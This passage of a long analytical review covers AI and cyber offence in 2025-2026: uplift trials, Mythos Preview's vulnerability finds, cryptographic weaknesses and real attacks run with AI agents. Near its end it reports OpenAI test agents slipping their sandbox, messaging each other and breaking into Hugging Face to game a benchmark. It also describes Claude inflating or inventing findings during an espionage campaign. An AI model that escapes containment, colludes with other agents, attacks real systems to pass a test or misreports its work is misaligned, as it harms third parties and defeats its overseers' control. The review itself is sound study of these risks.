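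A second analysis, which combined the effects task by task, did not reach statistical significance. It estimated a 59 percent chance that a random person with the code would do better than a random person without it, with an interval of 46 to 72 percent, where 50 percent would mean no difference. Eight tasks are few for this kind of analysis, and both results point in the same direction. Together they suggest a real but modest gain.

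Weaker performers seemed to benefit most. Among people who completed tasks in both settings, those below the 60th percentile closed an average of 47 percent of the gap to the top performers. Some of that improvement may be luck, since people who do unusually badly once tend to do better the next time, with or without help.

The clearest result for less-skilled people concerns reverse engineering. In *Decompiling the Synergy*, Basque, Doria and colleagues (2026) gave 24 novices and 24 experts two programs each, with a language model's help on one of them, chosen at random. The model raised novices' rate of comprehension by about 98 percent, which brought them level with the experts. The experts gained little, and false answers from the model sometimes harmed their work, particularly when they were looking for vulnerabilities. However, participants only had to read and explain code, not attack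 anything, and most of the novices were not really beginners. The researchers recruited mainly people who had already used language models for reverse engineering, including students who had taken courses in malware analysis.

These studies suggest that models help less-skilled people most, whereas less-skilled teams in the Hack The Box contest did worse with AI. Random assignment is a good reason to trust the trials more, but people classed as novices can differ in how well they use a model. In *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*, Tang, Janis and colleagues (2026) followed 41 people, mostly undergraduates, through a 24-hour hacking contest with an AI assistant. Among those who knew little about hacking but had often used AI for security problems, 64 percent earned medium or high scores. Among those with neither kind of experience, 85 percent solved at most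 one challenge. The groups were small and not randomly assigned, but the pattern would explain why a model can help some beginners a lot and others hardly at all.

### Why trials are hard to run and quick to age

*RCTs & Human Uplift Studies* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 16 people who had run or were running uplift trials in various fields, including one on hacking. Researchers who study misuse have to recruit students or professionals in place of real attackers, whose motives are different. An attacker who expects a ransom may work for weeks on a problem that a student would give up on after eight hours. The interviewee working on hacking also worried that the practice environments might not be realistic enough for the measured uplift to matter. And a trial that finds no uplift on one route to an attack does not rule out uplift on others.

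Keeping AI away from the comparison group is difficult too, since anyone can open a chatbot at home. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological risk, notes that even permitted web searches may now return AI-written answers. Both problems make the groups more alike, which shrinks the measured uplift. Some researchers hand out restricted laptops, or offer an amnesty afterwards to people who admit to cheating. Participants also know whether they have AI, and those who do may try harder, which would inflate the measured uplift.

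The model can change during a trial. The same interviewee noticed that a model had begun to refuse many more requests after an update, and the team could no longer get the old version. A three-month trial might test several versions of a model without the researchers knowing.

Even a perfectly run trial goes out of date quickly. Four new frontier models came out during a trial in which 153 novices spent eight weeks on biology laboratory work (discussed in METR, 2026).

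The trial found no significant effect of AI on whether people completed the core tasks. METR cautions that such a result depends on both what a model can do and how well participants use it, so it may understate what practised users could achieve. Transcripts from the same trial suggest another cause. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and colleagues, 2026) found that the mid-2025 models had often given the novices wrong advice, and that models from 2026 were right more often.

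RAND's hacking trial is similarly dated. It appeared in May 2026 and tested models released no later than August 2025. By December, OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra had beaten the hardest cyber range AISI had built, as Kovacs (2026) reports in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round*.

### The same challenges, attacked by agents

RAND's result was soon out of date. In a follow-up study published on 25 June, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026), RAND tested Claude Code, Anthropic's publicly available coding agent, on the trial's challenges, using Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. The agents solved every challenge, each in under an hour, including those that nearly all the human participants had failed to solve. Running the whole set cost less than 20 dollars.

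The researchers' prompts were simple and contained no meaningful knowledge of hacking. A person stepped in only occasionally, to deal with frozen processes. Sperisen and colleagues conclude that anyone who can install Claude Code can now solve these challenges, and that unskilled attackers will be able to exploit many unpatched systems very soon, if they cannot already.

Both studies used the same tasks, so the tasks cannot explain the difference. But the models were newer, and they also carried out the attacks themselves instead of advising a person. Running the 2025 models in Claude Code on the same challenges would show how much each change contributed.

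The contest that Tang and colleagues studied provides a partial answer. They also ran autonomous agents on its 17 challenges, using the same models that the participants' assistant offered. The best agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored 4,900 of a possible 7,700 points, which would have placed it second among the human teams. It ran for about four hours and cost less than $100. With Opus 4.1, one of the models in RAND's trial, the same agent would have come fifth. So a 2025 model acting autonomously could outperform most human teams, even though many of those teams had access to it as an assistant.

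The chat logs suggest why. Many participants pasted in a whole challenge and asked the assistant to solve it. They typically ran whatever commands it proposed and returned the output, with a median gap of 23 seconds, and they rejected fewer than 1 percent of its suggestions. An automated scaffold does the same job faster. Experts were more useful because they supplied hypotheses and details the model lacked. Users with little AI experience tended to give too little context and then follow the model into approaches that failed. They also accounted for 91 percent of the errors caused by safeguard refusals.

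However, an agent does not make up for a weak model. The best agent's score fell from 4,900 points to 1,100 when it used the older and smaller Haiku 3.5. Both changes therefore probably contributed to the improvement between RAND's two studies. The contest is also an imperfect experiment, because the agents had up to three attempts at each challenge and the human teams were not a random sample.

RAND's June study had no control group, and the researchers operated the agents themselves. Unlike the trial, it therefore tested the agents' capability, from which the researchers inferred what novices could do. That inference is reasonable for these challenges because the prompts required no expertise. In at least one case, though, a model saved time and money by using progress that a different model had left on the target, so the reported times and costs may be somewhat low for an attacker starting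 from scratch.

The inference is weaker for a real intrusion. A novice would have to choose a victim, notice when the agent had gone wrong, and profit from the attack without getting caught. Anthropic could also refuse the requests or close the account. Some low-skilled attackers evidently manage anyway. *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), a report by the US Congress's audit office, the GAO, cites one who used several commercial AI services in a widespread attack in February 2026, though that attack relied on stolen credentials and weak passwords.

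A trial that randomly assigned novices an agent, a chatbot or neither would test RAND's conclusion directly. It would also need defenders for the systems being attacked. Sperisen and colleagues point out that AI may be helping defenders too, which exercises against passive systems don't measure.

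## Security flaws that models have found in real software

People who build a cyber range put weaknesses in it for the player to find. A web browser has no flaws planted for this purpose, and other specialists have usually been searching it for years. Its developers can also check whether a flaw reported by a model is real. Such discoveries are therefore better evidence of what models can do in the real world than scores on an exercise. However, exercise scores are more useful for estimating how often a model succeeds, because AI companies choose which discoveries to announce and seldom publish how many searches found nothing.

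By 2024, models were finding a few security flaws in real software. That autumn, Google's agent Big Sleep found a memory error in SQLite, a database program built into most phones, before the faulty code reached an official release. In October 2025, OpenAI announced a similar agent, Aardvark, which had found flaws in open-source software. Ten of them had already received CVE numbers, the public identifiers for known vulnerabilities.

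A contest run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, gave a better idea of success rates. The organisers planted flaws in real open-source programs, so they knew what there was to find. In the August 2025 final, seven teams entered automated systems that combined language models with conventional tools. The systems found most of the planted flaws (54) and fixed 43. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted and produced 11 patches for them.

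### Claude Mythos Preview

Models found many more flaws in 2026. Opus 4.6 found about 500 zero-days in open-source software, according to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026). On 7 April Anthropic announced that Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws and could find and exploit zero-days in every major operating system and browser when a user directed it to. The company gave selected partners access through a programme called Project Glasswing so that they could repair their own software. It also used the model to search open-source projects for flaws.

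Mythos Preview's exploits were as new a development as the number of flaws it found. According to SecureWorld's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos Autonomously Discovers, Exploits Zero-Days* (2026), earlier models could identify flaws but rarely exploit them, whereas Mythos Preview did both with no human help after the first prompt. That independence applies to a single run, since people still decided what to search and sorted through the results. A working exploit is also only one part of an intrusion.

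Outsiders could check very little of this in April, because more than 99 percent of the flaws had no patch yet and Anthropic argued that describing them would be irresponsible. That is a good reason for secrecy, but it made the most alarming claims the hardest to test.

In May, Anthropic published counts showing that the model had reported 23,019 possible flaws in open-source projects and rated 6,202 of them as high or critical, the two most serious grades. Six independent security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic itself, examined 1,752 of those 6,202. Anthropic reports that 1,587 (90.6 percent) were real flaws and that 1,094 (62.4 percent) deserved a high or critical rating. The model had therefore overrated about three in ten of the 1,587 real flaws.

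The company applied the 62.4 percent rate to all 6,202 reports and estimated that the model had found nearly 3,900 serious flaws. This assumes that the unexamined reports are as accurate as the examined ones, so the estimate would be too high if reviewers began with the most convincing reports. Even the 1,094 confirmed flaws are far more than the earlier programmes had announced.

The security writer Bruce Schneier criticized the update in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*. He complained that almost none of the flaws had a patch and that Anthropic was asking people to take its word for the details. He also denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws.

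The flaws are of familiar kinds. *ProjectGlasswing Disclosure Vulnerability Security Update Advisory (Anthropic)*, a notice from the South Korean security company AhnLab, lists programs that write outside their allotted memory, fail to check permissions, or accept certificates they should reject. The affected software includes web servers, image-processing tools and an encryption library. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, reports over 10,000 serious flaws from the first month of Project Glasswing. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Glasswing* that outsiders can see only the flaws in open-source software, because partners such as Microsoft and Cisco can fix their own products without telling anyone.

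### From discovery to repair

Security researchers have a routine for handling a new flaw, which they call responsible or coordinated disclosure:

1. The finder confirms that the flaw is real and reports it privately to the program's *maintainers*, the people who look after its code.
2. The maintainers reproduce the problem, judge how serious it is, and write a fix that doesn't break anything else.
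3. They release the fix, usually with a public notice and a CVE number.
4. Everyone who runs the program installs the new version, which some do within hours and others never do.
5. The finder publishes the technical details.

The finder normally sets a deadline, often 90 days, and may publish the flaw after that even if no fix exists. Without a deadline, maintainers could ignore the report while their users remained at risk. The fourth step is also dangerous, because a published fix shows attackers where the flaw was.

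A model can speed up the search enormously, and so far the later steps have not kept pace. Anthropic's own counts for open-source software, which the Cloud Security Alliance reports for May and Cornelißen for November, show how far they have fallen behind:

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
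| Projects concerned | 281 | 680 |
| Flaws known to have a patch | 97 | 629 |
| Reported flaws with no known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of reported flaws that had been patched rose from 6 to 12 percent, while the backlog tripled. Between the two dates, the list of possible flaws grew by about 91 a day, the number reported to maintainers by about 21, and the number known to be patched by about 3. At that rate of patching, maintainers would need nearly four years to clear the November backlog, even if they received no new reports.

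Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number of patches in May: the 90-day periods had not run out, some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, and maintainers already had more reports than they could handle. Those 90-day periods have since run out. Even if all 629 patches had gone to flaws reported by 22 May, 967 of those flaws would still have had no known patch more than five months later. Some may have turned out to be duplicates or mistakes, but it is unlikely that most maintainers are meeting a 90-day deadline.

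Part of the delay comes before maintainers hear about a flaw. Anthropic calls human review "the rate limiting step" and says it has confirmed flaws that it has not had the capacity to report. The work then falls on maintainers, many of whom are unpaid. A company with staff and full control of its own systems can move much faster. Anthropic says it has fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues*, 2026), though many may have been minor.

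The harshest published assessment is *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) by VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data. It counts only 217 fixes. Cornelißen compared this count with Anthropic's dashboard and found that 217 counts entries marked "fixed" in a public ledger, while 629 counts all flaws for which maintainers have released a patch, whether or not they replied to the report. The larger figure seems better, because VulnCheck itself has found 442 CVEs that credit Anthropic, and maintainers usually have a fix ready when they publish a CVE.

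VulnCheck also notes that attackers are known to have used only two of those 442 flaws, and doubts that the rest are of much use to them. That may be right, but disclosure is meant to get flaws fixed before attackers learn of them, so a successful programme would produce the same low number.

The firm's doubts about the reliability of the reports are better founded. Outside firms have checked only 6,376 findings, about 17 percent of the total, and Anthropic's dashboard now lists 94.2 percent of those as valid. Since October, maintainers have also been able to sign up for a scanner that sends them reports directly, and at their request nearly 5,000 of those reports went out without human checking. The maintainers of curl, a program that transfers data over the internet, published 34 reports from the scanner. They rejected 19 as not being vulnerabilities, rated six as low severity, and had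 not yet assessed the other nine.

With 19 rejections in 25 decisions, curl's results fall far short of 94 percent valid, though curl is only one project and specialists have searched it so thoroughly that little may be left to find. Cornelißen notes that Anthropic counts as valid both duplicates and flaws that maintainers decline to fix, which may explain part of the gap. The findings that no outside firm has checked may also be less reliable than the checked ones. Anthropic concedes that some maintainers consider its severity ratings inflated. In late October curl stopped accepting private reports of low- and medium-severity flaws because of what its maintainers called an "avalanche" of reports from all sources.

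Anthropic nevertheless plans to shorten the deadline. From January 2027 it will publish the details of high- and critical-severity flaws after 30 days, EconoTimes reports. This may be justified if other people's models are finding the same flaws, since keeping a flaw secret doesn't protect users for long once several parties know about it. The ledger already lists more than 1,600 duplicates. But if maintainers cannot keep up, a shorter deadline will also make more flaws public before anyone has fixed them.

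### Weaknesses in cryptography

Cryptographic methods use mathematics to keep messages secret or prove who sent them. A weakness in such a method affects everything that uses it, and the only lasting fix is to replace the method, whereas a flaw in a single program can be fixed in that program.

The first results of this kind concerned methods that nobody relied on. In July Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two attacks that its researchers had developed using Mythos Preview. One seriously weakened HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures, and took the model about 60 hours, according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Says Claude Found New Attacks on HAWK and Reduced-Round AES*. The other improved on a known attack against a shortened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type, that scrambles the data seven times instead of at least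 ten. Other cryptographers can check the HAWK result by running the attack on a weaker version of the scheme, but checking the AES result takes expert analysis because that attack remains impractical.

Later work came closer to systems in use. RSA, a method that protects much of the internet, relies on the difficulty of *factoring* a very large number, or working out which two prime numbers were multiplied to make it. The longer the number, measured in bits, the safer the key. Ivezic (2026), in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*, reports that in September an Anthropic researcher used Claude and idle graphics chips to factor an 896-bit number. In November Google DeepMind announced that its agents, working with cryptographers, had found cheaper ways to forge signatures that use 1024-bit keys and to factor the keys themselves. These keys survive mainly in older systems. Keys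 of 2048 bits or more remain secure, according to Kovacs (2026), in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*.

On 2 December the NSA, the US agency for codebreaking and code-making, and two other agencies jointly stated that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptography currently in use". The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat", but the NSA told operators of the government's most sensitive networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, methods that are designed to withstand future quantum computers.

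The announcement caused some confusion because two days earlier Anthropic had published a theoretical attack on the post-quantum methods themselves. NIST (2026), which sets the standards for those methods, assessed Anthropic's research and remains confident in the methods. Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's NCSC, told journalists that the undisclosed discovery is separate from that research. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*, quotes him as saying that the discovery is new and valid. He did not expect criminals to be able to use it.

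Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI stated on 5 December that researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses in widely used cryptography while testing unreleased models. The companies had reported the weaknesses to the US government and agreed with it on what to disclose. They are withholding their methods and the exact dates, and have not named the algorithms. Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, had already said that he had been briefed. In a post quoted in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026), Prince advised people to assume that the problem affects anything using RSA or elliptic curves, two common cryptographic methods.

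The official confirmations make it very unlikely that the companies invented or badly misread the weaknesses. But the NCSC learned of the discovery from the Americans through classified channels, and no government has published anything that outsiders could test. The public therefore doesn't know how expensive an attack would be or how much the researchers guided the models. It is also unclear whether the two companies found the same weaknesses. If they did, a third laboratory could probably find them too. The companies justify the research by saying that other countries also have laboratories, and that finding a weakness early gives defenders time to act.

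Defenders will need that time, because a 90-day deadline makes little sense when they must replace an algorithm in countless programs and devices. Anthropic and OpenAI intend to move their own systems to post-quantum methods by the first half of 2027. The NCSC has not changed Britain's timetable, which gives the most important systems until the end of 2030, although about 70 percent of the country's internet traffic already has post-quantum protection. The NSA warns that adversaries are already storing encrypted messages in the hope of reading them later. A new algorithm cannot protect messages they have already copied.

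## Recorded attacks by people who used language models

Evidence that people use these abilities in real attacks comes mostly from AI companies, which can examine what their users ask for, and from the security firms and government agencies that investigate break-ins. Records up to 2024 showed attackers using models to draft emails and debug scripts. In 2025 some attackers began using models to carry out most of an intrusion.

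### The espionage campaign of September 2025

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic discovered that a group of users was breaking into organisations' networks with its coding agent, Claude Code. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions.

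The attackers had built their own scaffold around Claude and misled the model about the purpose of the work. They chose the targets, and Claude explored the networks, found vulnerabilities, wrote exploits, tried stolen passwords and sorted the stolen data by its value to an intelligence service. A person approved the move from exploring to attacking, the use of stolen passwords and the final choice of what to copy. In one typical sequence, Claude worked for one to four hours, and its operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack.

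Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work, meaning the hands-on steps of the intrusions. It inferred this from the pace and volume of requests, which reached several per second, but it does not define a unit of work. Claude's share of the sequence above would be between 86 and 99 percent if measured by working time, but close to zero if measured by decisions about whom to attack and what to steal. The estimate therefore reasonably describes who did the labour, but readers can infer little from it about who was in control.

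Claude also frequently overstated its findings and sometimes invented them. It reported passwords that didn't work and presented publicly available information as an important discovery. The operators had to check everything it claimed, which Anthropic regards as an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. These errors may help to explain why the group breached so few of its 30 targets, but Anthropic also spent ten days banning the group's accounts as it found them. Nobody knows how many targets a human team would have breached in the same time.

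Outside analysts were less impressed than Anthropic by the attackers' methods. In Woodward and Rogoyski's summary of the analysts' view, the tools were unsophisticated and largely open source, but the orchestration and volume were new. Anthropic agrees about the tools but concludes, more worryingly, that other groups could assemble the same ones.

The report is also hard to check. It gives no indicators of compromise, which are technical traces, such as the addresses of an attacker's servers, that other companies could look for in their own records. It also doesn't set out the evidence for blaming China. Anthropic says it shared information with the authorities and affected organisations, but outsiders had to trust a company that was describing the power of its own product. Woodward and Rogoyski suspect that AI developers, who need enormous investment, sometimes use warnings about dangerous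 models as marketing, but they accept that the campaign happened. The disclosure also reflected badly on Anthropic, because its safeguards had let a foreign state's hackers use Claude. Since then, other companies and several governments have described attacks run in much the same way.

### Extortion, malware and later espionage

A few months earlier, Anthropic (2025) had described a cruder operation, in which a criminal used Claude Code to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers and emergency services, and threatened to publish it unless they paid ransoms that sometimes exceeded $500,000. Claude helped to break into networks, studied the victims' finances to suggest how much to demand, and drafted the ransom notes. The criminal directed the operation throughout, unlike the Chinese group, which mostly approved work that Claude had already done.

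The same report covers a seller in Britain who offered ransomware (malware that encrypts a victim's files) for $400 to $1,200 a package. Claude wrote and repaired components that the seller apparently could not have produced alone. The seller advertised the packages and left the attacks to the buyers. The case is good evidence that a model can let an unskilled person make a saleable product, but poor evidence of harm, since an advertisement doesn't show that anyone bought the software or used it successfully.

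Some malware contacts a language model while it is running. Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) describes a program called PROMPTSTEAL, which a Russian military hacking group used against Ukraine. The program asks an open-weight model, hosted by an outside company, to write some of the commands that it runs on the victim's computer. People still had to choose the victims and get the program onto their machines. Google had not previously seen such malware in a live operation, and several similar programs that it examined were still experiments. The hosting company can disable a program like this by cutting off its access to the model.

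OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes more modest uses. In one case, Russian-speaking criminals had ChatGPT write and debug components for stealing passwords, then assembled the components themselves. OpenAI concluded that attackers were using AI to speed up old methods and were not gaining new offensive abilities from its models.

In the cases from 2026, attackers delegated more work to AI and stole more data. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Several of the attackers appeared to be affiliates of ShinyHunters, a collective that steals data and threatens to leak it. They took more than a terabyte of data from a technology provider, including millions of payment card records, and published some of it to press the victim to pay. One affiliate broke into a software company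 and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. The attacker then collected login tokens, which can be used in place of passwords, for more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours. AI agents did nearly all of that work, while people set the targets and reviewed what the agents had taken.

The affiliates also stole credentials for AI services from their victims and used one set for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Their requests would have appeared to come from a legitimate business, even to an AI company that vets its customers.

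The report also describes espionage by a group that Anthropic links to Midnight Blizzard, a Russian hacking group. The group targeted more than 20 organisations, mainly Ukrainian and European government bodies and companies that make drones or their parts. It stole email from at least eight organisations and more than 300,000 national identity records from a government authority in North Africa. AI agents built and ran much of the operation, from the phishing emails to the sorting of stolen data. When a security product recognised the group's malware, agents rewrote it until the product no longer did. The human operator mostly refined the agents' instructions.

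Security companies have long relied on such detections to slow attackers down, because skilled people used to need a lot of time to rewrite malware. Anthropic argues that capable attackers can now rewrite malware faster than defenders can respond, "at least in theory". The qualification is fair, because the report doesn't compare the two speeds.

Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable, so they don't represent ordinary misuse. It has also studied all 832 accounts that it banned for hacking-related activity between March 2025 and March 2026. *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), a summary by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, reports that 67.3 percent of the account holders had used AI to make offensive tools such as malware. This larger group still includes only people whom Anthropic caught.

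None of the hacking cases in the 2026 report involved Anthropic's strongest models, Fable and Mythos. Anthropic attributes this to its safeguards on those models, but attackers may not have needed the models, or Anthropic may have failed to notice the misuse. The cases show that attackers could steal on a very large scale with weaker models than those that had caused the most alarm.

### Attack software that anyone can download

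The Chinese group of 2025 had to build its own scaffold, but attackers could download one by July 2026, when a developer posted ARTEX, a free penetration-testing program, on the code-sharing site GitHub. ARTEX works with almost any language model and directs a team of AI agents that survey a target, try to break in and write up the results.

Attackers adopted ARTEX within weeks. JC Post's *FBI warning* (2026), a local news site's reprint of a November FBI alert, dates the misuse to August at the latest. The FBI warned that ARTEX lets people with minimal technical expertise attack several targets at once. In some intrusions, attackers went from first targeting to administrator-level access in under three hours. Attacks on South Korean financial institutions exposed the personal information of about 67,000 people. According to Martin's *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*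 (2026), the program was also reportedly used to breach the European Commission.

*FBI warns AI can carry out cyberattacks in hours* (Okeke, 2026) relays more detailed descriptions of two attacks from Microsoft's investigators. In the first, a group that Microsoft calls Storm-0940 used ARTEX to make more than 151,000 failed login attempts, at up to 2,900 a minute. These attempts are weak evidence of AI's capabilities, because they all failed and a simple script can also guess passwords quickly. In the second, an AI agent searched public code for access keys that companies had exposed by mistake, and within five minutes it was copying data from the cloud storage where one company kept its secrets. This attack is stronger evidence, because it required several different steps, each of which depended on the result of the one before.

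An attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina shows that an agent may need little direction. *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026) reports the details, which Eric Loui, an analyst at the security company CrowdStrike, described at a conference. The attacker named the target and asked the model to find a way in, without saying how. After 90 minutes the agent had found and exploited a common type of vulnerability. RAND's researchers had inferred in June that novices would soon be able to do this to poorly maintained systems. The case fits that prediction, although a person who gives rudimentary instructions is not necessarily a novice.

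Loui said CrowdStrike was tracking dozens of groups that increasingly leave decisions to AI agents. Many get by with older models, whose safeguards he described as easy to overcome.

The developer of ARTEX removed it from GitHub on 8 October, but other people had already copied it. ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026) cites a count of 8,427 ARTEX control panels that were visible on the internet between June and late November, of which 7,596 first appeared after the removal. The count includes panels that belong to researchers and authorised testers and omits panels behind a firewall, so it does not measure the number of attackers. It still leaves little doubt that the program spread after its developer withdrew it.

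### Official warnings and totals

In June 2026 the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that AI would fundamentally change both attack and defence, and that "the timeline is not years, it is months". In the three months after the warning, software makers issued patches at record rates, but experts did not observe a comparable rise in attacks, according to Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*.

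In early November, officials were still waiting for that rise. Richard Horne, head of Britain's NCSC, said there was a "real prospect" of an unprecedented increase in incidents over the coming months. He said the danger came from old vulnerabilities that attackers could now find and exploit on a huge scale. But *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) adds that experts had not seen a matching increase in exploitation as more flaws were found.

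On 24 November, the NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Organisations in several sectors had reported incidents involving ARTEX and similar programs, with effects ranging from outages to attackers taking over systems. The reported facts do not include the number of incidents, so the size of the rise is unclear.

This and what officials were saying three weeks earlier can both be true. Agent-run attacks were rare before the summer, so they could multiply several times over and still be a small part of all attacks. Some attackers may also have switched to agents for break-ins they would have attempted anyway, which would increase AI-assisted attacks without raising the total.

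Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches through unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). The daily rate rose from fewer than 7 to about 52, an increase of nearly eightfold or more. Many of the breaches are thought to involve AI, but the figures include all unauthorised access.

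On 5 December the FBI issued a second, broader warning, *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), which states that attackers have run AI-enabled campaigns around the world since at least October against government, law enforcement and other critical sectors. *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (Skinner, 2026) explains that the warning uses "super intelligence" because an executive order tells federal agencies to use that term in place of "artificial intelligence". The FBI named no victims or culprits and gave no total. CISA said the same week that it had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools at federal agencies, state and local governments, and operators of critical infrastructure.

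### What the reports can and cannot measure

An AI company sees misuse only of its own models, and attackers who run an open-weight model on their own hardware leave no record with any developer. The NCSC attributes the autumn attacks to programs like ARTEX combined with cheap open models or with access bought from illegal resellers. The companies' reports therefore probably miss much of the fastest-growing activity. Their counts also depend on how thoroughly they look for misuse. If Anthropic bans twice as many accounts next year, the cause could be more misuse or better detection.

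Government agencies and security firms can study attacks involving many different models, but they often have to infer that an attacker used one at all. A victim's records show what reached its network but seldom what produced it. The FBI lists signs such as very fast decisions and rapid changes to failed requests, though ordinary automation can produce some of the same signs. Investigators can be more confident when they find a tool's name in the evidence or find the attacker's own equipment. In November, for example, Google researchers discovered an attacker's exposed server with an AI system built to exploit weaknesses before companies could patch them. Investigators can also miss a model's use, because attackers who hide their tools well will look like people working by hand.

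Official alerts could also account for some of the marked rise. After an alert describes the signs of an AI-assisted attack, organisations search their records for those signs and report incidents they would previously have ignored or put down to something else. This is unlikely to explain all of the rise, since ARTEX did not exist before July and investigators have tied specific thefts to it.

More reports also don't necessarily mean more damage. One break-in at a supplier can lead to a separate report from every customer whose data it held. If each of the 200 or so customers in the ShinyHunters case had reported a breach, that one intrusion would have produced as many reports as Japan received in a month of spring. Many reported breaches cost very little, but an attack on a hospital can do severe harm. None of the autumn figures measures money lost, patients turned away or days of disruption.

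Widespread outages can be mistaken for attacks. In November, outages in the United States affected Microsoft platforms and several federal agencies. Skinner reports that officials attributed most of them to technical problems. According to Johnson, some appear to have come from the rush to install patches for flaws that AI had found, which would mean that AI contributed to the damage indirectly.

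The British NCSC's statement is specifically about AI-assisted attacks but gives no figure. Japan's figure is large, and the increase was too sudden for gradual changes in reporting to explain, but its link to AI is mostly conjecture. Together with the documented cases, this evidence makes it likely that agents caused a real increase in attacks in autumn 2026, though it isn't enough to estimate the size of the increase or how much harm it did.

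### Whether AI has transformed attackers' operations

In 2025, OpenAI thought that AI helped attackers do familiar things faster. Sceptics still have good evidence for this. The NCSC found nothing new in the weaknesses that attackers exploited this autumn, and said the AI programs gave attackers "no new capability". It believes that standard security practice would have prevented nearly everything it saw. Woodward and Rogoyski reached a similar conclusion about earlier campaigns, which relied on unpatched systems, default passwords and exposed services. They judge that AI does not yet get attackers into well-maintained systems.

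Yet the same NCSC post credits these programs with "an uplift in capability". The two statements are consistent because "capability" can mean either the techniques an attacker has or how efficiently the attacker can use them. An agent may use only techniques that a competent attacker already has, but work faster, search more thoroughly, and cost so little that its owner can run many at once. NCSC makes the same distinction in *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), where it expects AI to increase attackers' speed, scale and efficiency without fundamentally changing their goals.

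This makes a difference for most victims. A small firm with an old flaw in its website used to be safe, even if the flaw was easy to exploit, because no skilled attacker had found the time to look. Once an agent can check every such firm for a few dollars, the same flaw becomes dangerous. As of autumn 2026, the public evidence is still consistent with the claim that AI has not given attackers new methods. It no longer fits the stronger claim that AI has not transformed their operations, because there are cases in which agents do nearly all of the work of a theft from dozens of organisations in a day and a half.

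For now, agents that try everything in quick succession generate a lot of suspicious traffic, so a company that monitors its network has a good chance of noticing them. The NCSC warns that this advantage may not last if developers prioritise stealth in future programs. Many of the easiest targets don't have anyone monitoring their networks, so they don't benefit from it.

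## Attacks that models made on real systems during tests

In the summer of 2026, during tests of their hacking ability, models from several developers attacked real organisations that nobody had told them to attack. In each case, the limits that should have kept the test away from real targets failed or did not exist. In the other recorded attacks, a person had decided to break into someone else's network, however much of the work the models did.

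### OpenAI's models and Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets. On 16 July it announced that an AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its own models had carried out the attack during internal testing.

The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks in which a model must exploit a piece of software to retrieve a flag. OpenAI wanted to know the most its models could do and what safeguards they would need before release, so it ran them without its usual classifiers. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models also lacked the standard instructions that customers' versions receive, no automatic reviewer checked their actions, and no monitor read their *chain of thought*, the notes a model writes as it works. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI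 never meant to release, but GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that they got onto the internet anyway and found a place to leave each other messages, which about 1,200 of them used between 7 and 13 July. Many were stuck on their tasks. The tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these made up 93 percent of the tasks that the agents discussed. The agents guessed that Hugging Face might hold the answers and broke in to look for them.

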